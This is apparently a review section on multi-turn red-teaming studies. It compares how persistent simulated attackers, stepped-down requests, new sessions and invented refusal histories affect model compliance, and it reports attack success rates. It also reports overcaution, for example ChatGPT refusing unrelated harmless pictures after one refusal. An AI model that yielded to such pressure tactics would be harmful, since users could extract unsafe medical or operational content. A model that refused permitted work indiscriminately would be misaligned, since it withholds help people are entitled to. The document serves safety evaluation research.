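In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) followed the same requests from the first turn to the last. They added three follow-up messages to each of 466 questions from PatientSafetyBench, an existing medical benchmark. The questions cover harmful medical advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, health misinformation and discrimination. GPT-4o-mini graded each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

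Sheoran and Hao used three kinds of simulated patient. The first sent prewritten follow-ups that put increasing pressure on the model. The second applied the same kinds of pressure in the same order but reworded each message in response to the model's last reply. The third, a free attacker, read the whole conversation and chose its own approach. GPT-4o-mini played this role too. The main target was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, but they also ran the free attacker against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

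| Target and simulated patient | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, messages written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reworded messages | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, free attacker | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, free attacker | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Rewording the messages made almost no difference by turn four, while letting the attacker choose its approach freely added 19 points. The attacker simply restated the request in 51.1% of its messages at turn two.

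GPT-4.1-mini and Claude gave unsafe replies at statistically indistinguishable rates at turn one, but by turn four GPT-4.1-mini did so 19 times as often as Claude. Claude seemed to treat persistence as a warning sign. It called the patient's approach manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies.

These percentages show how many replies were unsafe at each turn, not how many conversations had produced an unsafe reply by then, so the last column is not E. The percentages do set lower limits on E. Under the free attacker, 65.2% of GPT-4.1-mini's first replies were safe and its unsafe rate then rose by 44 points, so at least two-thirds of the conversations that began safely had an unsafe reply by turn four. For Claude, E is at least 31.8%, because that share of conversations had an unsafe reply at turn one. Its 4.1% rate at turn four means that Claude had usually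 stopped giving unsafe replies by then, even in conversations that began with one.

Claude's results also depended on the attacker. When Sheoran and Hao used another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the follow-ups, the unsafe rate at turn two was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The later turns of that test are unusable because the attacking copy increasingly refused to write the messages, from 7.9% of conversations at turn two to 53.9% at turn four. The software passed these refusals to the target as if a patient had sent them, so the target had nothing harmful to refuse and looked safer than it was.

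"Unsafe" also covers a wide range of replies. Of the 466 conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and the free attacker, about 367 had an unsafe reply at turn four, but only 38 of those replies were full violations. The rate of unsafe first replies varied by subject. For misdiagnosis, it was 69.7%, perhaps because a patient who lists symptoms and asks what is wrong invites a diagnosis, and it rose by only 15 points. For misinformation, the rate rose from 15.0% to 83.8%, so most of the failures came after follow-up pressure.

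Sheoran and Hao ran one conversation per question in each condition. Turn one was the same in all three GPT-4.1-mini rows, so those rows happen to work as a repeat test of that turn. The overall rate varied by only half a point, but the totals don't show whether the same questions failed each time.

They also tested a classifier as a defence. It checks each incoming message for the five kinds of risk and, if it detects one, adds a note for the model on what the risk is and how to respond. With the classifier on, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate against the free attacker fell from 34.8% to 17.2% at turn one, from 77.7% to 46.1% at turn two and from 78.8% to 26.6% at turn four.

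By turn four, the classifier identified the correct kind of risk less than half the time, but it failed to detect any risk in only 1.5% of messages at that turn. The defence still worked because even a note about the wrong risk made the model more careful.

False alarms are the main drawback. The classifier, itself based on GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 45 of 100 harmless messages. A version based on Claude Sonnet flagged 16, but Sheoran and Hao did not test it as a defence. They warn that almost half of safe patient questions would trigger the GPT version in practice. Ordinary patients' questions would probably cause fewer false alarms than that, because the 100 messages came from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts designed to look like unsafe ones.

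### How the harmful request enters the conversation

In *MultiTurnPSB*, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate jumped at turn two, while in *SafeDialBench* (2025), models' safety scores held for three or four turns and then fell sharply. The tests' designs may explain the difference. In *MultiTurnPSB*, the patient asks the risky question at once and then presses the model, so a model that refuses at first can comply on the next turn. *SafeDialBench* describes conversations that move gradually from harmless subjects to unsafe ones, so the model may have nothing to refuse for the first few turns. A three-turn test would catch most failures under immediate pressure but could miss all of those that follow a gradual change of subject.

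A safety score can also fall during a gradual conversation without the model becoming less careful. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical test, describes an example that begins with a harmless question, becomes ethically doubtful on the next turn and ends with a harmful request, so the request changes along with the turn number. To separate the two effects, a tester would also have to send the final request on its own. The collection also favours conversations likely to succeed, because its makers had language models write them and discarded those that failed due to a refusal or a network error.

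*MultiBreak* (2026) partly addresses this problem by writing single-turn and multi-turn attacks for the same set of harmful aims. The multi-turn versions succeeded more often. In the five categories where single messages had succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by as much as 44.8%. Choosing these categories exaggerates the increase somewhat, because some of them will have scored low by chance and would score higher in any second test.

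A small average difference can also hide many attacks that work in only one format. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an early comparison of the same attacks in both formats, found that single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-turn versions 24.1%. But 41.7% of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus worked only over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message, and none worked only over several turns. These models are long out of date, but the comparison shows why testers should publish results for each request as well as the averages.

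### Tasks that take many turns

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found no general tendency for refusals to weaken over several turns. They tested eight open-weight models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools such as email or web search. In the single-turn test, they checked whether the model's first response called the tool needed for the harmful task. In the multi-turn test, they let the model work on the task until the run ended, then counted how many runs ended in a refusal.

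The two refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the eight models. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn test and four less often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest difference, refusing 7.5% of tasks in the single-turn test and 31.6% in the multi-turn test. None of the other seven models differed by more than 7.1 points, and without Llama-3.1-8B the average difference would be 3.8 points. For individual tasks, the two tests had the same majority outcome in 88.5% of cases.

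This is compatible with Cisco's results because the extra turns served a different purpose. In the Cisco and *MultiTurnPSB* tests, an attacker used them to try to get the model to comply, whereas in the AgentHarm runs the model used them to carry out the task, and no simulated user pressed it after a refusal. The runs therefore provide little evidence about overturned refusals, but they suggest that working through a task step by step doesn't by itself make these models more or less likely to refuse.

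Rodríguez and colleagues call the comparison indicative rather than controlled, because the prompt wording and the available tools also differed. The single-turn test included seven general-purpose tools that the multi-turn test left out. This could matter, since their main finding is that tools have a large effect on refusal. All eight models refused less often when instructed to carry out a task using tools than when given a purely conversational request for the same task. The refusal rate fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 94.1% to 9.6%. Access to tools made far more difference for these models than the number of turns.

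### What developers publish

Developers also publish refusal rates in their system or model cards. According to Chang and colleagues, OpenAI's card for its gpt-oss models gives GPT-OSS-20b refusal scores of 0.960 to 0.982 on tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, meaning that 1.8% to 4% of attempts succeeded. Cisco found a fairly close single-turn success rate of 6.35% for the same model, but its multi-turn rate was 39.66%, much higher than the other two figures would lead a customer to expect.

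Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's adversarial cybersecurity prompts can't be used as a multi-turn rate either. A reader would first need to know how many turns each attacker had, whether the attacker could react to refusals, and how many times OpenAI ran each prompt.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. Conley and Chang welcomed these as a step towards openness, but noted in May 2026 that they focused on catastrophic capabilities rather than detailed single-turn and multi-turn rates. They want every developer to publish both rates and to break down the multi-turn results by type of attack. They also propose a manual review before release for any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would have applied to eight of their 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 would not have needed that review,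 even though its multi-turn rate was at least four times its single-turn rate, because both rates were fairly low.

### After the first harmful answer

At best, these tests measure whether a model eventually complies within a limited number of turns. Few of the published results show whether a model that has complied once will keep helping, although some tests produced data that could show this.

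In *MultiTurnPSB*, for example, simulated patients sent all three follow-ups even if the model had already given an unsafe reply. Under the free attacker, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate was 77.7% at turn two, 77.5% at turn three and 78.8% at turn four. Between 34% and 77.5% of the conversations must therefore have had unsafe replies at all three turns, depending on how much the safe replies overlapped. Sheoran and Hao added up the results separately for each turn, but they could find the true share by following each conversation from turn to turn.

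The AgentHarm runs offer another partial measure, because a grader scored how much of each harmful task the model completed. In runs where the model used the harmful tool, seven of the eight models met between 69% and 89% of the grading criteria on average, while Llama-3.1-8B met 46%. Once these models had begun a harmful task, they usually carried out much of it. However, each run tested a single request carried out over many steps, and models might respond differently to a user who returns with further requests.

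None of the comparisons reports how often a request that has succeeded once succeeds again in a fresh session. Rodríguez and colleagues generated eight separate replies to each of three wordings of a request, or 24 replies per request in each single-turn condition. But they averaged the results, and an average can't be used to distinguish a chatbot like Random from one like Fixed.

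## Experiments on what an earlier refusal changes

When a simulated user presses a model over several turns, the wording, the number of tries and the conversation so far all change together, so the success rate can't isolate the effect of an earlier refusal. A cleaner experiment ends every conversation with the same request, word for word, and varies only what comes before it. Any difference in compliance beyond chance then comes from the earlier conversation.

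An earlier refusal could make a model more likely to refuse again, for consistency with its last reply, or less likely, because a modest request might look acceptable next to an extreme one.

### One request after four openings

Jordan based his experiment on the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, in which a person makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller request. Later reviews found a reliable but small effect.

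Jordan's 60 small requests each ask for a critical opinion, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The larger version demands a ranking of every airline, presented as objective fact, with an insult for anyone who disagrees. Every conversation ended with the small request, and one of four openings came before it:

- nothing, so that the model received the request alone
- the larger version of the same request, which the model usually refused
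- a harmless factual question on the same topic
- the larger version of a request on a different topic, which the model also usually refused

He ran each request ten times per condition on nine models, so each cell of the table below covers 600 conversations. Two models from other companies graded each final reply, which counted as compliance only if both agreed. The last column shows how much compliance changed, in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval, when the request came after its larger version rather than alone.

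| Model | Alone | After harmless question | After unrelated refusal | After larger request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% | +36.5 (28.2 to 45.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 (17.2 to 35.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% | +16.7 (8.2 to 25.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 (4.8 to 22.7) |
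| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 (−1.8 to 12.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% | −2.2 (−6.0 to 1.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% | −15.5 (−22.7 to −8.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 (−25.3 to −6.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% | −23.0 (−31.5 to −15.2) |

The figures for the unrelated refusal come from a separate run, in which Jordan also repeated the request-alone and larger-request conditions. No model's rate in either repeated condition changed by more than 2.1 points between runs, so the large differences between models can't be due to chance.

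Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when given the request alone. Opening with the larger request made Opus 5 comply more often and Gemini less often, and both changes occurred on 29 of the 60 requests. The direction of the change doesn't follow the models' size or age. Four of the five Anthropic models complied more often after the larger request, and the fifth, Haiku, complied less often.

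Jordan had kept only requests that Opus 5 refused at least once in four trial runs. Some of those refusals will have happened by chance, so for his baseline he measured each request alone again during the experiment instead of reusing the trial runs.

### What each comparison rules out

A previous exchange alone does not explain Opus 5's increase, because asking the harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points.

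The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Haiku 4.5 complied 13.8% of the time after the larger request and 0.3% after the harmless question. A tester who ran only those two conditions would report that making the larger request first raised compliance by 13.5 points, even though it lowered compliance by 16 points compared with asking directly.

The unrelated refusal tests whether any refusal would have had the same effect as the related one. On its own, it raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, by 16.8 and 10.7 points, and clearly lowered it on five other models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. On all nine models, compliance was higher after the larger version of the same request than after the unrelated one, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. Stepping down from a larger request therefore seems to raise compliance on every model, but on several the gain is too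 small to offset the drop caused by the earlier turn.

Jordan's design lacks a harmless question on a different topic, so it can't separate the effect of a refusal from that of a change of subject. The harmless question on the same topic lowered Haiku's compliance to 0.3%, the same level as after the unrelated refusal, and GPT-5 mini complied far less often after the harmless question than after the unrelated refusal. For these opinion questions, some of the apparent effect of a refusal may therefore come from having any earlier turn.

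The models also didn't always refuse the larger request. Opus 5 clearly refused it in only 57.5% of conversations. When it did, it complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time, compared with at least 97% otherwise. The 42.3% rate is 13 points higher than when the smaller request was made alone, which understates the gain because Opus 5's refusals were concentrated on the topics where it was most reluctant. For each smaller request, Jordan compared compliance after a clear refusal with compliance when the request was made alone, and found a gain of 33.7 points. The gain is 27.0 points if requests with more conversations that began with a clear refusal are given more weight.

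Even these cases are not overturned refusals, because the model never granted the request it had refused. It granted a smaller one.

### When the request is for something usable

The gain disappeared when Jordan turned to requests from public benchmarks. He gave each of six models requests it had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, for a total of 399 combinations of model and request, and ran one conversation per condition. No model complied significantly more often after refusing a larger version. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests, the interval runs from a fall of 33.3 points to a rise of 6.7. In conversations where the model actually refused the larger request, compliance fell by 16.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro (interval 4.0 to 28.0) and by 28.0 points on Gemini 3 Flash (12.0 to 48.0).

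The benchmark requests also give better evidence about the effect of a refusal. With these requests, a harmless opening question no longer lowered compliance, but an unrelated refusal still lowered it on every model with at least 20 requests. Merely having an earlier turn can't explain that drop. The change of subject could still explain it, although Jordan drew the unrelated request from the same benchmark category.

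Jordan suggests that the two sets of requests differ in what the user would receive. About 92% of the refused benchmark requests that his graders could classify were for something usable, such as instructions or code, whereas the 60 opinion questions called only for a judgement. If a model tends to continue the policy of its last reply, it could still give an opinion after refusing to declare a ranking objectively true, but after refusing to write instructions it would tend to refuse shorter ones too. This explanation fits the results, but Jordan observed only the models' replies, not their internal workings.

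In a related test, he rewrote 265 of the refused benchmark requests to ask for an explanation of the topic instead of usable material. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. A multi-turn attacker that shifts from requesting instructions to requesting explanations could therefore be credited with a success even if the model never provides what it refused.

### Cybersecurity questions after an invented refusal

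Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, ran a similar experiment on cybersecurity, which worries safety testers more than opinions about airlines do. They used 150 real questions from a security forum, which three cybersecurity experts sorted into 50 harmless, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk requests. An ambiguous request might come from someone securing a system or from someone attacking it.

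They first put each request to eight models directly. They then sent the ambiguous ones again after an invented history in which the assistant had twice refused or twice accepted the same request. Because the tested model had not written those replies, the experiment measures how it responds to an apparent record of its behaviour, which may differ from how it responds to decisions it actually made. The advantage of inventing the history is that every model saw the same refusals, whereas Jordan's models sometimes answered when he needed them to refuse.

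Yang and colleagues sorted the outcomes into four groups. In the table, "limited help" means a useful reply that withholds the operational part. They count these replies separately from "compliance", so their definition of compliance is narrower than one that includes partial answers.

| Outcome, out of 400 | Asked directly | After two refusals | After two acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 301 | 231 | 324 |
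| Limited help | 76 | 128 | 57 |
| Refusal | 9 | 35 | 7 |
| Provider block | 14 | 6 | 12 |

The refused history lowered compliance by 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 12.0 to 23.0). Most of this drop was a shift to limited help. Outright refusals rose only from 9 to 35 in 400, or 6.5 points, so a tester who counted only those would miss most of the change. The accepted history raised compliance by 5.75 points (95% interval 1.5 to 10.25).

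The main rates count a provider block as a failure to comply. Yang and colleagues also recalculated them using only pairs in which the model itself wrote both replies. The models then complied with 301 of 386 requests (78%) when asked directly and 227 (59%) after the refused history. In the comparison with the accepted history, they complied with 298 of 380 requests (78%) when asked directly and 319 (84%) after that history. The totals differ because different pairs were blocked in each comparison. Excluding the blocks makes the effect of the refused history slightly larger, so provider filters do not explain it.

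Filters blocked 14 ambiguous requests when the researchers asked directly. When the same requests followed an earlier refusal, 8 of them reached the model, which complied with 4. All the blocks occurred on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Jordan had set blocks aside, assuming that earlier turns can't affect them, but here they changed with the history or varied from run to run.

Compliance fell after a refused history on all eight models, from 2 fewer compliant replies out of 50 for Qwen3-Next to 19 fewer for GLM-5. It fell again when Yang and colleagues repeated 20 requests three times each on five models, from 93.0% when asked directly to 74.3% after refusals. The rise after an accepted history did not recur in that repeat, where compliance was 90.0%, slightly below the direct rate. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied least after acceptances, with 35 of 50 requests, compared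 with 39 after refusals and 47 when asked directly.

A smaller control tested all eight models on 20 ambiguous requests. Compliance was 42% after refusals of the same request, 68% after acceptance of an unrelated request about a password reset, and 77% after acceptances of the same request. Much of the gap between refused and accepted histories therefore doesn't depend on the assistant having accepted that particular request. The control didn't include refusals of an unrelated request, so it doesn't show whether the effect of a refusal depends on which request was refused.

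### Refused pictures in ChatGPT

*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) found a much blunter effect in ChatGPT's web version. DeVilling ran 40 conversations with GPT-5.1 by hand on one day in November 2025. Thirty began with a request to remove the watermark from a photograph of a room. ChatGPT refused, and it also refused a follow-up request to recreate the room without copying the picture. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated, harmless pictures, including a coffee cup on a table, and for a short computer program.

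ChatGPT refused to make 116 of the 120 harmless pictures but wrote the program every time. In ten control conversations, which began with the harmless requests, it made all 40 pictures.

Each conversation contributed four of the 120 requests, so the requests are not independent tests. ChatGPT refused all four pictures in 26 of the 30 conversations, and three of the four in the rest. The contrast is still very large when each conversation is counted once, since all 30 with the earlier refusals had at least three more and the ten controls had none. However, the refusal rate in the controls is less certain than DeVilling's upper limit of 8.8% suggests, because the same calculation for ten independent conversations gives a limit of about 31%.

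The larger problem is that the controls differed in several ways at once, with no photograph, no earlier exchange and no refusal. A conversation that began with the same photograph and a permitted question about it would have helped to show whether the earlier refusals or the copyrighted picture caused the later refusals.

The cause of the picture refusals is also unclear. DeVilling suggests that the system may have marked the whole conversation after the first violation, or that a filter may have read the earlier messages along with each new request. Either would explain why programs still worked. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT attributed the refusals to earlier requests, but a model's account of its own safeguards is weak evidence. If an outside filter made the decision, the 116 cases were provider blocks, and we can learn little about trained refusal from them.

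The effect lasted as long as DeVilling kept trying, never more than about ten minutes, and starting a new conversation ended it. DeVilling also reports that the refusals did not decline over time. That analysis is weak because its counts add up to 117 refusals instead of 116, and because it includes all 30 conversations even though the first 20 were not systematically timed. The study covers one product on one day, and the same model might behave differently through OpenAI's API.

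### Why persistence can still succeed

Even if an earlier refusal makes the next one more likely, pressing a model can still work because a multi-turn test gives the attacker several replies in which to succeed. The experiments with a fixed final request measure the chance of compliance in only one reply, so their results are compatible with the large gaps Cisco found between single-turn and multi-turn rates.

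Suppose a chatbot complies with 30% of requests when asked directly, but once it has refused, the rate drops to 15% at each later turn. After four more turns, it will have complied in 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%, of the conversations that began with a refusal. Eventual compliance is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.48, or about 63%, which is more than double the initial rate even though the refusal halved the chance of compliance at each later turn.

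The user would have done better to start a new conversation. If each new conversation had an independent 30% chance of success, five of them would produce at least one success 83% of the time. Some users do retry this way. *RAW* (2026), a study of real chat logs, describes a user who sent the same yes-or-no question twice in one month. The user abandoned the conversation in which the chatbot refused and continued the one in which it answered.

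A persistent user can also give the model new information, which the experiments with a fixed final request deliberately prevent. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In some conversations, the simulated user explained that purpose. In others, the user only objected, rephrased the request or sent filler messages. The researchers listed the harmless information each user needed and counted how many items on the list the model supplied.

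In these conversations, models responded much more to new information than to pressure. The share of the checklist that they supplied rose over the conversation by 23.8 to 51.0 points with an explanation and by 4.6 to 19.9 points without one. Replies to a bare objection supplied 7.1 points less than the model's average and were no safer.

The same openness also increases the risk of harmful replies. When users explained themselves, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply was higher on every model than the share with a harmful first reply. It rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the rise is expected because the first figure covers one reply and the second covers the worst of about four. Still, conversations that began with an outright refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with partial help. Zheng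 and colleagues knew that their simulated users had harmless purposes, but a model can't verify a user's purpose, and a user with a harmful aim can offer the same explanation.

Models also respond differently to pressure. In Sheoran and Hao's simulated patient conversations, the same attacker raised GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's. An average over many models can hide both effects.

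Ordinary multi-turn results can exaggerate the protection a refusal gives. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), attacks on six older models succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.64% of those where the model's first reply was a refusal. About 29% of conversations began that way, so attacks must have succeeded in roughly 74% of the rest. The researchers attribute the difference to the refusal staying in the model's context. But models refuse some requests at once because they strongly resist those requests, which would probably have succeeded less often even with no refusal in the history. Yang and colleagues avoided this bias by testing every ambiguous request with and without an earlier refusal, and they found a much smaller drop.

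### Harmless requests as a control

A chatbot that complies less after a refusal may have become more careful or merely less useful. Suppose the school's tutor refuses to write an essay on the Hanseatic League, and the pupil then asks when the League last met. A careful tutor would still answer, since refusing would make it less useful without protecting the pupil's coursework.

A tester who sends only harmful requests can't distinguish these tutors. After an earlier refusal, both might comply with 20% of harmful requests instead of 40%, which the tester would report as the same improvement. But one might still answer 97% of harmless questions, down from 98%, while the other answers only 50%.

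The effect in DeVilling's results is clearly indiscriminate, since a coffee cup is unrelated to a watermark. In the experiment with invented refusals, by contrast, the eight models complied with 397 of 400 harmless cybersecurity requests that followed a refusal. Their extra caution was largely confined to ambiguous requests.

Harmless requests fared worse in another part of the same study. Yang and colleagues built dialogues that took a request through an explanation, a discussion of feasibility and a limited example, then asked for another version. They compared the model's final reply with its reply to the original request.

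| Kind of request | Compliance when asked directly | Compliance after the dialogue | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 199 of 200 | 180 of 200 | −9.5 |
| Ambiguous | 144 of 200 | 99 of 200 | −22.5 |
| High-risk | 102 of 200 | 64 of 200 | −19.0 |

Compliance with harmless requests fell about half as much as compliance with high-risk ones, so the models were partly distinguishing between the two and partly becoming less helpful overall. The final message also differed from the direct request, so the change in wording may account for some of the fall. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, accounted for the whole net loss. Sonnet's compliant replies fell from 67 out of 75 to 20.

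These totals also mask a change in the opposite direction. Filters blocked 29 of the direct requests and none of the dialogues, and the models complied in 14 of the 29 conversations where a filter had blocked the direct request. Without separate counts, those 14 would have offset part of the fall in the models' own compliance.

Over-refusal can also build up without any single refusal starting it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, designed to reveal exaggerated caution. When the models could see their recent replies, full compliance fell and refusals rose as the conversation went on. Harder prompts late in a scenario could cause such a rise, so testers also need to run the same prompts without the history, as this study did.

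The choice of harmless requests also affects what an experiment can detect. In Jordan's screening of six models, the models themselves refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Questions that models almost always answer can reveal a collapse like the one in ChatGPT, but they would barely show a slight increase in caution. That increase would be easier to detect with requests close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, though graders are also more likely to disagree about which of those requests are harmless.

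Here too, filter blocks need to be counted separately from the model's own refusals. Across the 7,664 prompts in that screening, Opus 5 refused 790 and a provider filter blocked another 794. The benchmarks label 517 of the blocked prompts harmless, and training Opus 5 to refuse less often would not get any of those 517 answered.

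## Experiments with long conversations and returning users

To measure sustained compliance, researchers have to continue the conversation after the safeguard fails, or bring the same user back later. Several experiments from 2026 continue the conversation, but very few bring the user back.

### Grading fifty replies instead of five

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) continued grading chatbot replies long after the first unsafe one. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a clinician and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for the same thing. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each of the chatbot's replies safe or unsafe.

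In the shorter experiment, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step, so each opening request grew into a tree with 2,048 branches by the chatbot's sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis grew ten trees for each model and request. Trees soon become too large to follow, so in the longer experiment the researchers followed 2,500 single lines of conversation for each model and request, up to the 51st reply. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

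| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, Llama's safe share fell by 57 points over the five replies after the first, and by another 21 points over the next 45. A six-turn test would have captured most of that drop, but would not have shown whether the models recover later. These three did not, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Sheoran and Hao's medical conversations.

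The figures for the first reply are the least certain because each tree has only two first replies. Ten trees give 20 replies, and even if all of them are safe, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Because Salmani and Lewis tested only two requests, they present their results as evidence that such a decline can happen and don't estimate how common it is.

It is also unclear why the chatbot's replies grew less safe as the conversations went on. The classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe over time, about half or more of them after the first 15 to 20 exchanges. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the chatbot's earlier concessions, which stay in its context, make further ones more likely. But the simulated user can still request the next step of a harmful task in a message that looks harmless, and a classifier given the whole conversation may be more likely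 to label a reply unsafe because of what came before it. Differences between the models are also hard to interpret, because a copy of each model played the simulated user, so a better chatbot may also have faced a better attacker.

### When the user is the one who refuses

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which the user refuses, rather than the chatbot as in the tests described so far. A simulated user tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot recommends outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a friend, and the user declines. The recommendation is the safeguard, and it fails when the chatbot stops making it.

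The researchers tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. They used 15 opening messages, five for each level of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and an intention to act. The user declined help after every reply that recommended it, up to ten times. Once a reply left out the recommendation, or the user had declined ten times, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten scripted lines about medieval history. Each chatbot received every opening ten times, which made 150 conversations per chatbot.

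The chatbots recommended help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. A single-turn test would therefore have given all 17 chatbots nearly the same score. They differed much more in persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table lists the chatbots from most to least persistent. The first two columns are shares of conversations and the last two are shares of replies.

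| Chatbot | Still recommending after ten refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject | Asked about safety while the user declined | Asked about safety after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.3% | 96.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 59.6% |
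| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13.3% | 66.0% | 95.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 4.7% | 50.3% | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 87.8% | 8.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 79.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
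| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 97.2% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 99.4% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 58.7% | 90.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 22.7% |

Counting how many replies a safeguard lasts is a suitable way to measure sustained failure. An overturned refusal is a single event, so a test can end when it happens. A chatbot that has to keep recommending help can stop doing so at any reply, and the count identifies which one. The user then sends eleven more messages to test whether the chatbot starts recommending help again.

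The recommendation to seek help often returned after the change of subject. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped it at the first refusal but recommended help again in 76% of conversations after the subject changed, compared with 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A ranking by persistence alone would put both near the bottom. The count may also understate persistence, because the user stops declining after the first reply without a recommendation, and the chatbot might have repeated the recommendation if the user had declined once more.

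A chatbot can also stop recommending help but still ask whether the user is safe. All four Claude models asked about safety in more than 90% of their replies while the user was declining help, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent chatbot, did so in 2%. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 asked what stood in the way. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be, so the persistence counts don't measure safety.

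Severity made less difference to persistence than the choice of chatbot. The average was 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead, 3.30 after active thoughts of suicide and 4.27 after a stated intention. Severity made more difference after the change of subject, when chatbots recommended help again in 40.0% of conversations involving a passive wish, 52.6% involving active thoughts and 68.4% involving a stated intention. After adjusting for differences between chatbots, the researchers report that the odds of this were about ten times as high for an intention as for a passive wish, although the unadjusted percentage was less than twice as high.

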